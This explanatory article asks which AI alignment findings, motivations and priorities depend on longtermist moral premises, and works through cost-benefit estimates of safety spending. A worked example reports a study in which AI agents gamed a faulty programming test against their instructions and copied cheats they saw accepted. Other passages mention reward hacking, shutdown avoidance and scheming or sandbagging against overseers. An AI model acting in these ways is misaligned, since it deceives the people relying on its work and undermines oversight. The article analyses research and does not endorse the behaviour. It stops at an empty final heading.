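# Which technical alignment results depend on longtermist premises and which stand without them

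## Longtermism, its rivals and alignment research

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what the people responsible for them, or affected by them, want. Longtermism is, roughly, the philosophical view that making the distant future go better is among the most important moral tasks people have today (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, *Essays on Longtermism*, 2025). Many of those who first argued for alignment research were longtermists, and donors close to them paid for much of the early work, although an engineering field does not obviously need a theory about people who may live thousands of years from now. Someone who is not a longtermist and has to decide whether to fund or rely on the research needs to know which parts depend on longtermism.

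### What longtermists claim

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) distinguishes longtermism from a stronger version of it. Longtermism is the view that we should be particularly concerned with ensuring that the far future goes well. Strong longtermism is the view that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. The "far future" here means everything after some surprisingly distant date, such as a hundred years from the moment of decision.

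They then define the strong version precisely. Their claim about value is that, in the most important decisions people now face, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and delivers much larger benefits there than in the near future. They add a claim about duty, that people ought to choose such an option.

Both versions rest on several claims that people tend to accept or reject together, though they could accept some without the others. The least contested is that people's welfare matters no less because they live later. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as nearly essential. Their argument fails if one discounts future welfare at even a modest yearly rate merely because it is in the future.

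A more divisive claim is that adding lives makes the world better. One can think that a person born in 2300 will deserve clean air as much as anyone, and still deny that it would be a loss if that person never existed. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) explicitly assumes that a life has the same value whether it already exists or has yet to begin, and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he saw it between the two wars, because only the second ends human history.

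On those assumptions, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk has a very large expected value. Bostrom estimates that Earth alone could support at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, is then worth at least 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation.

That product will persuade only someone who also accepts that small chances of vast value should guide action. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice that makes many people reluctant to accept this: you can save a thousand lives for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times more lives in expectation, but if you take it, a thousand people will almost certainly die for nothing. Philosophers call the willingness to gamble like this "fanaticism", and Greaves and MacAskill consider it one of the most plausible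 ways their argument could fail. Their main reply is that a whole society faces much better odds. They suggest that $1 billion of careful spending would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, and people wear cycle helmets to guard against smaller risks than that. A single donor's $10,000 would proportionally shift the odds by about one in ten billion, and they are less sure of their argument in that case.

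The last claim is that we can predictably affect the far future. The effects of most actions may fade or become impossible to guess. Greaves and MacAskill themselves imagine a longtermist in the Middle Ages, who would probably have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by violence, and never thought of promoting science. They respond to the worry about fading effects by arguing that the world can enter "persistent states", conditions that last for an extremely long time once they begin. Extinction is one, and permanent rule by a superintelligent AI is another, whether the AI has seized power for its own ends or carries on a dictator's programme. If the world may soon enter one of these states, work that changes which one it enters has effects that do not fade.

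Preventing extinction has enormous far-future value only if extra lives make the world better. Greaves and MacAskill think AI takeover is different, because a large population would exist whether or not AI took over, and safety work would affect how well those lives go. They concede that the population after a takeover might consist almost entirely of AIs, so this argument avoids the dispute over extra lives only by assuming that such AIs would matter morally.

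### Three rival standpoints

People who take a present-generation view count the interests of those alive now and give no weight to whether future people come to exist. The main family of such views in philosophy is called "person-affecting" and holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. On this view, if humanity died out, the absence of later generations would be worse for no one. The deaths of everyone now living would still be a catastrophe, so someone can hold the view and still fear AI. "Wide" versions of the view, unlike "narrow" ones, allow comparisons between futures that contain different people, by matching up the people in each and asking how well off they are. Greaves and MacAskill expect those who hold the wide versions to agree with longtermists about AI takeover.

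On a rights-based view, people have claims that limit what anyone may do and that larger total benefits to others do not simply outweigh. Contractualists, who hold one version of this view, test a principle by the strongest complaint that any one person could make against it. People who hold rights-based views object to adding up benefits across people, but they can still care about future generations. Greaves and MacAskill reply that any plausible theory must let minor constraints and personal freedoms give way when the stakes are high enough, as they do in wartime, though they allow that some acts, such as torture, may stay forbidden whatever the stakes. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, rejects the principle behind that reply, and therefore the inference from what would be best to what people must do.

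Sceptics think AI takeover or extinction is too unlikely, or too poorly understood, to guide research. This is a view about facts, so a person can combine it with any of the moral positions above. A sceptic may even be a convinced longtermist who would rather spend the money on pandemics. Some sceptics doubt particular steps in the reasoning, as the philosopher David Thorstad does with the argument that advanced AI will seek power. Others doubt the numbers. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, point out that estimates of when human-level AI will arrive come from polling experts about something without precedent, so they reflect personal judgments rather than observed frequencies, such as how often a coin lands heads.

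### What alignment researchers do

Four research agendas account for much of the field. One is scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot reliably check unaided. A person may be unable to verify ten thousand lines of code or a long scientific argument, so researchers test AI assistants that find errors, debates between models, and ways to get more from a small number of careful human checks.

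Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computation produces its outputs. A trained neural network has billions of numerical settings that nobody wrote by hand. Researchers look for patterns in the network that correspond to recognisable concepts or steps of reasoning, then alter those patterns to see whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted.

Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction, retraining and shutdown. But a system that picks the actions that best complete its task will, other things equal, pick actions that keep it running, because it can't complete the task once it is off. Researchers look for designs and training methods that remove this incentive.

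An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. One evaluator might check whether a model can break into a computer network, and another might check whether it misreports its own work when an honest report would lower its score. Developers and governments use the results to decide whether a model is fit for release and what safeguards it needs.

### How alignment became a longtermist cause

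The association owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. In 2003 he argued that total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, implies that we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. By 2013 he had a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which was to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. He named machine intelligence among the likely sources of such a catastrophe. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the classic account of the danger from AI, in which a machine of human-level ability improves itself, gathers resources to serve its goals, guards against threats to its survival and ends up in control.

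Funding then came from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky announced that the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) would make risks from advanced AI a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he observed that only a few organisations worked on reducing these risks, that most of them had ties to effective altruism, and that few of their staff had much experience in mainstream AI research. He put the chance of "transformative" AI, comparable in its effects to the industrial revolution, at 10% or more within twenty years. He did not think a globally catastrophic accident was likely overall, but he was reasoning in terms of expected value and wanted to consider unlikely events with very high stakes. This reasoning requires acting on modest probabilities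 but does not require counting future people.

A month later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described much the same technical problems without the philosophy. The researchers, most of them machine-learning specialists at Google Brain and OpenAI, defined accidents as cases where a designer had some objective in mind and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They acknowledged the public discussion of superintelligence but said that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively. Their running example was an office cleaning robot. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision, which is an example of reward hacking, or scoring well on the measure without doing the intended task. The robot also illustrates the problem of scalable oversight, because it must treat a stray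 sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone but can only occasionally ask the staff what is rubbish and what is lost property.

Karnofsky had also used reward hacking as an example. In his version, a future system with wide access to the world tampers with its own reward sensor and then avoids shutdown for as long as possible. This is the robot's flaw in a far more capable machine. He later added a link to *Concrete Problems* to his post for readers who wanted more on the technical challenges, and Greaves and MacAskill cite the paper when they describe AI safety research in their case for strong longtermism. The same research agenda has therefore served both as ordinary engineering and as a means of protecting the far future. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe matched three of the original paper's problems to real-world cases, but argued that frameworks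 of this kind leave out important parts of what went wrong.

### The dispute

Müller and Spielkamp write for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. They treat alignment funding as a product of longtermist thinking. Their examples include OpenAI's grants for research on aligning superhuman systems, $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety, and the British government's Alignment Project. They object that multiplying even a 1% chance of catastrophe by endless future generations makes it outweigh any present violation of human rights. They grant that future individuals matter, and they define longtermism in its strong form, as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions.

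Their evidence is uneven. The link to longtermism is plausible for Open Philanthropy, given its roots in effective altruism. But the Alignment Project's stated reason, which they quote, is that today's methods of training and controlling AI are probably insufficient for tomorrow's systems, and a government could believe that without considering the far future. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list the belief that longtermism motivates alignment work as part of a stereotype. They find that the values in the field's agenda are mainly utilitarian and include concern for future generations, but one of the root disagreements they name is over how likely AI is to escape human control.

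Some people inside effective altruism were just as unhappy with the longtermist label. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) cited a then-current forecast that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, and told readers under about fifty that "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know". He thought that opening with the moral standing of people in the year 30,000 was a roundabout way to raise the alarm. He accepted that longtermists and people who count only the living can have different priorities. Suppose poverty is a tenth as bad as death, and a funder can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a war that kills ten billion. Counting only the living, each option is equivalent to preventing 100 million deaths, but a longtermist would prefer to prevent the war.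 Alexander doubted that real funders ever face such a clear-cut choice.

A few months later a pseudonymous writer, a 23-year-old man in Britain, combined the same forecast with a 7.9% chance that such AI, once built, would bring existential catastrophe. He estimated his own chance of dying from AI within thirty years at 3.7%, against 5.3% from natural causes. A reader found an error in the method that slightly lowers AI's share. The writer also admitted that self-interest would not justify a career in the field, since one person's work barely changes their own risk. His case still depends on concern for other people, but they can all be alive today.

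MacAskill replied to Alexander later in 2022, agreeing that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years. But he called the practical agreement between longtermists and others fragile, and described three ways it might break. Developers might solve alignment and then use AI to lock in poor values permanently, which would matter most to people who care about the long run. People who think mainly of their own generation might decide that the benefits of advanced AI, possibly including a very long life, outweigh a small risk of misalignment, and push to build it faster. Or progress might slow, the danger to people alive today might shrink, and those who had joined the effort out of fear for their own lives would move on to something else.

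## How to test a result for dependence on a moral premise

MacAskill's three scenarios would change why people do alignment research and how much of it they want, but not what any past experiment found. Whether "alignment research" depends on longtermism is therefore too coarse a question to answer without first dividing a research programme into its parts.

### The steps

A research programme has four parts. The finding is what researchers showed, and the motivation is the reason for doing the work. The priority is how the work ranks against other uses of the same money and people, and the success criterion is what would count as enough. Someone can accept the finding and the motivation but reject the priority, for example because they would rather spend the next million on malaria nets.

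The next step is to list the moral and factual premises of each part separately. "Possible future lives count as much as present ones" is a moral premise. "AI may take control from people this century" and "this research would make that less likely" are factual premises. Bostrom's sum contains both kinds, since it relies on a moral premise about the value of lives that have not begun and a factual one about the size of the reduction in risk.

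The next step is to replace the longtermist premise with a rival. Removing it is not enough, because everyone decides from some moral view, and another premise may support the argument just as well. The present-generation and rights-based views each replace an item on the moral list. The sceptical view replaces an item on the factual list, so the tester keeps the same values and lowers the probability.

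Finally, record a verdict for each part under each rival:

- It *stands* if the rival view supports it about as well as longtermism did.
- It *stands with less weight* if a reason survives but a weaker one, so that other work may now come first.
- It *changes its target* if people who hold the rival view would still want the work, but aimed at a different harm or held to a different standard.
- It *falls* if the rival view gives no reason for it.

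A part of a result depends on longtermism if removing the longtermist premise makes that part fail or changes its target. If the part only becomes less important, that matters mainly for claims about priority, because a priority ranking is based only on importance.

### Why a finding needs no moral premise

A mathematical theorem is true if it follows from its axioms, and those axioms do not include claims about what is good. Measurement is much the same. If 94 out of 100 programs contain a certain line of code, a longtermist and a critic of longtermism will both get 94 if they count correctly. Values affect the earlier decision that this line is worth counting.

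The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* lists four stages, taken from the sociologist Max Weber, at which values might affect science: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis, and applying the results. Hardly anyone denies that interests and funders influence the choice of problem and the use of results, but philosophers argue about the other two stages.

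Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot accept a hypothesis without making a moral judgment. Evidence is never conclusive, so a scientist who declares a drug safe has implicitly decided how bad a mistake would be. Carl Hempel answered by separating how strongly the evidence supports a claim from the decision to accept it, and confined moral values to the decision. The four-part test follows Hempel by treating the strength of the evidence as part of the finding and the judgment that it is strong enough to act on as part of the success criterion.

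Heather Douglas raises a harder objection. She argues that researchers who classify disputed samples have to consider the harm of underestimating a danger, as in experiments on whether dioxin gave rats cancer, where experts disagreed about which tissue samples were cancerous. If she is right, the data already depend on a moral judgment. But once the researchers publish their rule for classifying samples, whether the count is correct under that rule doesn't depend on anyone's values, and a reader with other values can ask for a recount under a different rule. Findings are therefore free of moral premises when researchers state them together with their definitions. "The model often behaved dangerously" does not qualify, because "dangerously" mixes a description with a judgment.

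### A worked example: cheating that spreads between AI agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether AI agents, models that plan and use tools with little human direction, learn to cheat from one another. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade them to bypass the tests or write special cases for them, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents submitted correct code that failed or reported the fault, while cheating agents wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

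Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of them using a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in writing beforehand. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Software marked code that passed the visible tests as accepted and the rest as rejected. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Other models varied. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

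To find out what drove the copying, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed what agents read about it. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the reviewed code cheated. Even without an example, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when Vaid told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty file and were not told this.

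The largest experiment placed agents in twelve networks of 256. Each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Over three rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while agents without one cheated 2% of the time. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

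Vaid never mentions the far future, and removing longtermism from the study's own argument would change nothing. The test is more informative for a longtermist funder who supports the work because misconduct that spreads between AI systems might one day help them take control. These are the verdicts when each rival view replaces that funder's own:

| Part | The longtermist funder's version | Present-generation view | Rights-based view | Sceptical view |
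|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Most agents copy a cheat they have seen accepted | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Motivation | Spreading misconduct could help AI take control | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Priority | High, if the work lowers the risk of takeover at all | Less weight | Changes target | Less weight |
| Success criterion | Almost no hidden misconduct in far more capable systems | Changes target | Changes target | Changes target |

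The finding does not depend on the moral connotations of "cheating", because Vaid defined the term. Code counted as a cheat if it named particular test inputs, adjusted a value to satisfy a test against the rules, or altered the test file. A general formula that happened to fit the visible tests counted as honest. A stricter definition might give higher figures, and someone who thinks the agents sensibly worked around a broken test can use another word, but neither changes the count under Vaid's definition. The serious doubts are scientific, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

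Vaid's motivation is that agents increasingly do consequential work in teams, where one violation can reach every member. This requires only a slight moral premise, that it is bad for people to rely on work that only appears to pass its checks, and all four views accept it. The factual premise is that such things happen outside designed experiments. A sceptic about takeover can accept both premises. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes fraudulent proofs spreading through a library that the agents shared. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* covers cases where unwanted behaviour seems to have passed between agents, although it is unclear how strongly.

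The views first disagree about priority. Vaid asks only that alignment researchers study groups of agents as well as single models, and does not rank this work against other causes. Our funder multiplies a small change in the chance of catastrophe by an enormous future, so even a weak connection to takeover could put the study ahead of cheaper ways to catch bad code. Someone who counts only the living multiplies by a much smaller number, though it may still be large if they expect takeover in their lifetime. The sceptic counts only the harm from faulty software, so the study has to compete with ordinary quality control. A contractualist would look for the person with the strongest complaint, perhaps a patient whose medical software passed a rigged test, and would want researchers to start with uses like that even if they are rare.

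When agents could see one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 cheated. After honest agents posted one warning, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, only 2 did. Whether 2 in 80 meets the success criterion depends on the moral view. A sceptic can treat it as a software defect rate and compare the harm from the remaining faults with the value of the work. On a rights-based view, it matters who has to live with those faults and whether they agreed to. A rate measured on cheats plainly visible in the submitted code will hardly reassure a longtermist funder, who wants evidence about misconduct that capable systems conceal. Someone who gives moral weight only to people alive now but expects a takeover soon would want the same kind of evidence, and might accept a higher remaining risk.

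### Judging a result by its authors' motives

The easiest way to misuse the test is to look only at who did the research and why. Motives are a reason to check for bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes how often tobacco, food and drug companies have skewed research in their own favour. It defines this fault as breaking a field's usual standards in order to reach a desired result, so finding it requires examining the methods. A longtermist's finding is like any other if the research followed those standards.

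A fairer complaint concerns what researchers choose to look for. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes an earlier criticism by Ahmed and colleagues that proposals from the AI safety community have converged on "a narrow set of technical solutions" and leave out work from outside the community's ideological and disciplinary boundaries. If that is right, useful results are missing, but that is no reason to disbelieve the existing ones. Under the four-part test, the criticism counts as an objection to the field's priorities.

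Critics can also be wrong about what motivates alignment research. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) sorted the reasons that alignment papers gave for their work and found that the growing autonomy of AI systems was among the most prominent. It also found that the idea of superintelligence had strongly influenced the field but was not representative of the problem. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers gathered up to November 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, where models fail on mislabelled or unusual data. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behaviour", which included corrigibility and a few papers on existential risk. They conclude that AI safety research is a natural extension of older engineering work on the safety of aircraft and other complex systems.

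That is good evidence about AI safety broadly, but weaker evidence about alignment. The search included AI papers with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" in their titles, abstracts or keywords, so it found a lot of work on noisy data. It also left out most preprints and the online forums where, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, much AI safety discussion takes place.

### Mistaking a factual disagreement for a moral one

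Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, find that the common division of research on AI and society into "near-term" and "long-term" work conflates four separate matters: how advanced the AI systems are, how far in the future their effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. These do not always go together. For example, today's algorithms might entrench inequality so deeply that nobody can later undo it, which would give a longtermist a reason to study systems already in use.

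The labels also lead people to misunderstand what they disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now. They read a remark by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng in a similar way. Ng said he does not worry about advanced AI for the same reason he does not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that nobody can work productively on the problem yet, though the remark can sound like indifference to future people.

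One way to check whether a dispute over research priorities is factual or moral is to have both sides suppose the same probability of disaster and the same chance that research would help. If they would then fund the same work, their dispute was factual. This check is better than the inference Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) make in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. They argue that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who put other aims first must find takeover implausible, and the disagreement is about facts. But someone might think takeover fairly likely and still put today's injustices first because they believe we owe most to the worst off, which is one of the moral disagreements Prunkl and Whittlestone list. Or they might think takeover likely and see nothing useful to do about it.

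The two lists of premises also affect each other. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that longtermists increasingly rest their case on existential risk and name AI as its leading source, so doubts about the factual claim that advanced AI will seek power may weaken the case for longtermism.

### Assuming that a shared method means a shared goal

Two people can support the same technique for purposes that conflict. Jha and colleagues distinguish three ideals that researchers call "alignment":

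- **Task reliability**: the system does what its developers and users want. A chatbot that ignores instructions fails.
- **Social judiciousness**: the system, in the setting where people use it, does not create or worsen harmful social trends. A recommender that maximises clicks exactly as its designers intended, and leaves its users addicted, is reliable and still fails.
- **Takeover avoidance**: the system does not pursue undesirable effects in the world. The main fear is of a future system that hides its real objective until people can no longer interfere.

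These technical aims do not correspond to particular moral views. For example, a longtermist and someone who counts only those alive today can both want to avoid a takeover.

The main example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Reducing it makes a model more reliable, which pleases people who worry about misinformation, but it also makes the model more competent. A model that understands its own situation more accurately might be better at scheming against its overseers or deliberately underperforming on tests. A researcher who fears AI takeover could therefore oppose the improvement unless it came with specific safeguards.

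The alignment researchers in this example all mean well, but *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that people could deliberately misuse the same methods. It still rejects calls to halt the research, partly because poorly aligned chatbots have already contributed to suicides.

Jha and colleagues consider the objection that the three ideals converge well enough in practice and rarely conflict. They concede that some projects serve several ideals at once, such as filtering harmful material out of training data or having outsiders evaluate models. But they reply that even evaluations vary so much that an official might commission a test of whether a model can copy itself when the real worry is racial bias. They add that anyone who claims the ideals broadly agree needs to argue for it, and that they have found no such argument in print.

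The reply is weaker than the hallucination example. An official who orders the wrong test wastes money and misses the bias, but the test does not make the bias worse. The official has measured the wrong thing, which does not show that the ideals conflict. Hallucination would be a real conflict if the mechanism works as described. Jha and colleagues have shown that conflicts are possible, but they leave to future research the question of how often such fixes increase abilities relevant to scheming, so a funder has to check each intervention separately.

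In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety and found a good deal of shared method. Researchers in both fields build models of human values and preferences, audit systems and study how models reach their outputs. Their aims differ in that last area, where ethics researchers have mostly worked on explaining automated decisions to the people affected, while safety researchers want to understand, monitor and control the model. An explanation that helps a rejected loan applicant appeal may be useless for finding a model's hidden objective, so the two fields can use the same technique but judge its success by different criteria.

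The same comparison found that 95.4% of the papers were "disengaged" from the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring also counts papers that had no reason to discuss the other field, such as one on noisy data. A language model assigned the scores. When the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, they agreed with it only moderately at first, and substantially after reading its reasons and revising some of their own scores. They warn that this lack of engagement between the fields preserves caricatures, including the belief that people who work on AI safety are all strong longtermists.

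Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations joined authors from the same camp. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, and Roytburg and Miller take this as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But the share was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of it reflects the shape of the network. By their keyword count, 51% of authors with at least two papers had worked on both subjects.

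Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between the two groups are more social and institutional than intellectual, and they recommend shared benchmarks and joint conference tracks. Jha and colleagues think those proposals are premature, because a map of who works together cannot show whether the groups' aims conflict. They also mistakenly describe the study as an analysis of citations.

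## What safety research is worth if only living people count

The four-part test can show that a reason for alignment research holds without longtermism, but not how strong that reason is. Its strength depends on how much the research reduces risk, how many people would otherwise die, and what else the money could buy. Economists and philosophers have estimated all three, sometimes giving future generations no weight.

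### A cost-benefit test

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley take the method that American agencies use for road safety and pollution rules and apply it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together, these risks come to about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. On those figures, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

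Shulman and Thornley then describe a package of preventive measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that it would cut the risk of global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five billion out of fewer than nine billion people, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
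2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Suppose the government pays the whole cost at the start and the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade. Discounting at 7% a year means dividing by 1.07<sup>10</sup>, which leaves $646 billion.

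The $7 million is a "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were already alive in 2025. Their share of the benefit, about $517 billion, still exceeds the cost. The method also gives the far future very little weight. It discounts benefits at 7% a year, so a death averted a century from now counts for less than 1/800 as much as a death averted today.

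The 0.1-point cut in risk is the weakest figure because nobody has measured it. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a vast set of worlds that fit our evidence about 2025, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Their best guess is 0.5 points, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. The margin is thin on the cautious figures, because if only living Americans count, the package stops paying for itself once the cut in risk drops below about 0.08 points.

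Even if the package passes comfortably, that doesn't show what alignment research is worth, because most of the money goes to pandemics. They receive about $300 billion of the itemised $319.6 billion, while AI safety and governance together receive at most $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley show that the pandemic measures can pass on their own. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost each year. Someone who thought AI takeover was impossible could therefore still endorse nearly the whole package.

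The AI portion needs a separate test, which can use the same conversion rates. If only living Americans count, $10 billion of AI work breaks even if it lowers the risk of global catastrophe this decade by about 0.002 percentage points, or one chance in 50,000. That is a low threshold for a government. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion buys a one-in-100,000 reduction. At that rate, $10 billion would buy about five times the break-even reduction, if returns held steady and most of the danger fell within the decade. But their estimate is for the coming century, and it is a judgment rather than a measurement.

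### How much of national income to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers only AI and asks how much a society should spend, rather than whether one package is worthwhile. He assumes that AI will arrive regardless and doesn't address how much danger is worth accepting for faster growth, which his earlier work covers.

His starting point is Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Policymakers value an American life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. How much to spend then depends on how much safety the money buys. At the best level of spending, one more dollar on safety is worth exactly as much as one more dollar of consumption, which gives the formula

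s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

In this formula, s is the share of income spent on reducing extinction risk, and δ is the probability of extinction. V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and yearly consumption is $56,000, V is about 180. η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. For a rough estimate, Jones sets δ at 1% and η at 0.01, which makes s about 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

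In the full model, spending lowers the risk quickly at first and then more slowly, towards a minimum that no amount of money can reduce. The baseline has a single 1% risk of extinction, ten years away. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. This spending share is much higher than the rough estimate, mainly because η is 0.275 rather than 0.01. Jones assumes the effectiveness of spending rather than estimating it from the record of safety research, and he does not specify what the money would buy.

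To allow for this uncertainty, he runs ten million simulations with different values. For example, the initial risk varies from 0% to 2%, and the removable share of it from none to all. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP and is at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations. For the United States, 1% of GDP is roughly $280 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley's AI budget is about $1 billion a year.

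The best amount to spend is zero in 33.1% of the simulations. The first dollar buys the most safety, so if even that dollar is worth less than a dollar of consumption, society should spend nothing. By Jones's approximate rule, this happens when the product of three numbers is below 1: the fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (one half in the baseline), the number of years of spending (ten), and the value of removing all the removable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). The baseline product is 3, but it would be 0.3 if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. A sceptic who assumes that lower risk can therefore accept the whole model, including the value of $10 million per life, and conclude that society should spend nothing.

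Jones also tries adding future generations, counting as many future people as there are people now and valuing each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, which triples the stakes. The baseline share rises from 15.8% to 29.5% and the average across simulations from 8.1% to 18.4%, while the proportion of simulations with a zero share falls to 15.0%. But nearly doubling the baseline spending lowers the remaining risk only from 0.67% to 0.56%, so in this model concern for the future affects the budget much more than it affects safety.

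### The same reduction on longtermist assumptions

Jones considers a future with one extra population the size of today's, while Greaves and MacAskill give three much larger estimates of the expected number of future beings. The most restricted, 10<sup>14</sup>, assumes that ten billion people live on Earth in each of the next 10,000 centuries. Their low estimate, 10<sup>18</sup>, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity fills the solar system. They consider their main estimate, 10<sup>24</sup>, conservative because the largest scenarios dominate any average. Even a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way would contribute 10<sup>32</sup>.

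Suppose Shulman and Thornley's package cut the risk of extinction, and not just of global catastrophe, by 0.1 percentage points. It would save 10<sup>11</sup> future lives in expectation on the restricted estimate and 10<sup>21</sup> on the main one. Among people alive today, it would prevent at least five million deaths worldwide. The smallest longtermist figure, 10<sup>11</sup>, is 20,000 times that minimum.

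Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that spending $1 billion on AI safety would remove a hundredth of that risk, which gives their one-in-100,000 figure. Each $100 then does as much good as saving 100 lives on their restricted estimate, a million on their low estimate and a trillion on their main estimate. Spending $100 on malaria nets saves about 0.025 lives, or one life per $4,000.

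### Overshoot

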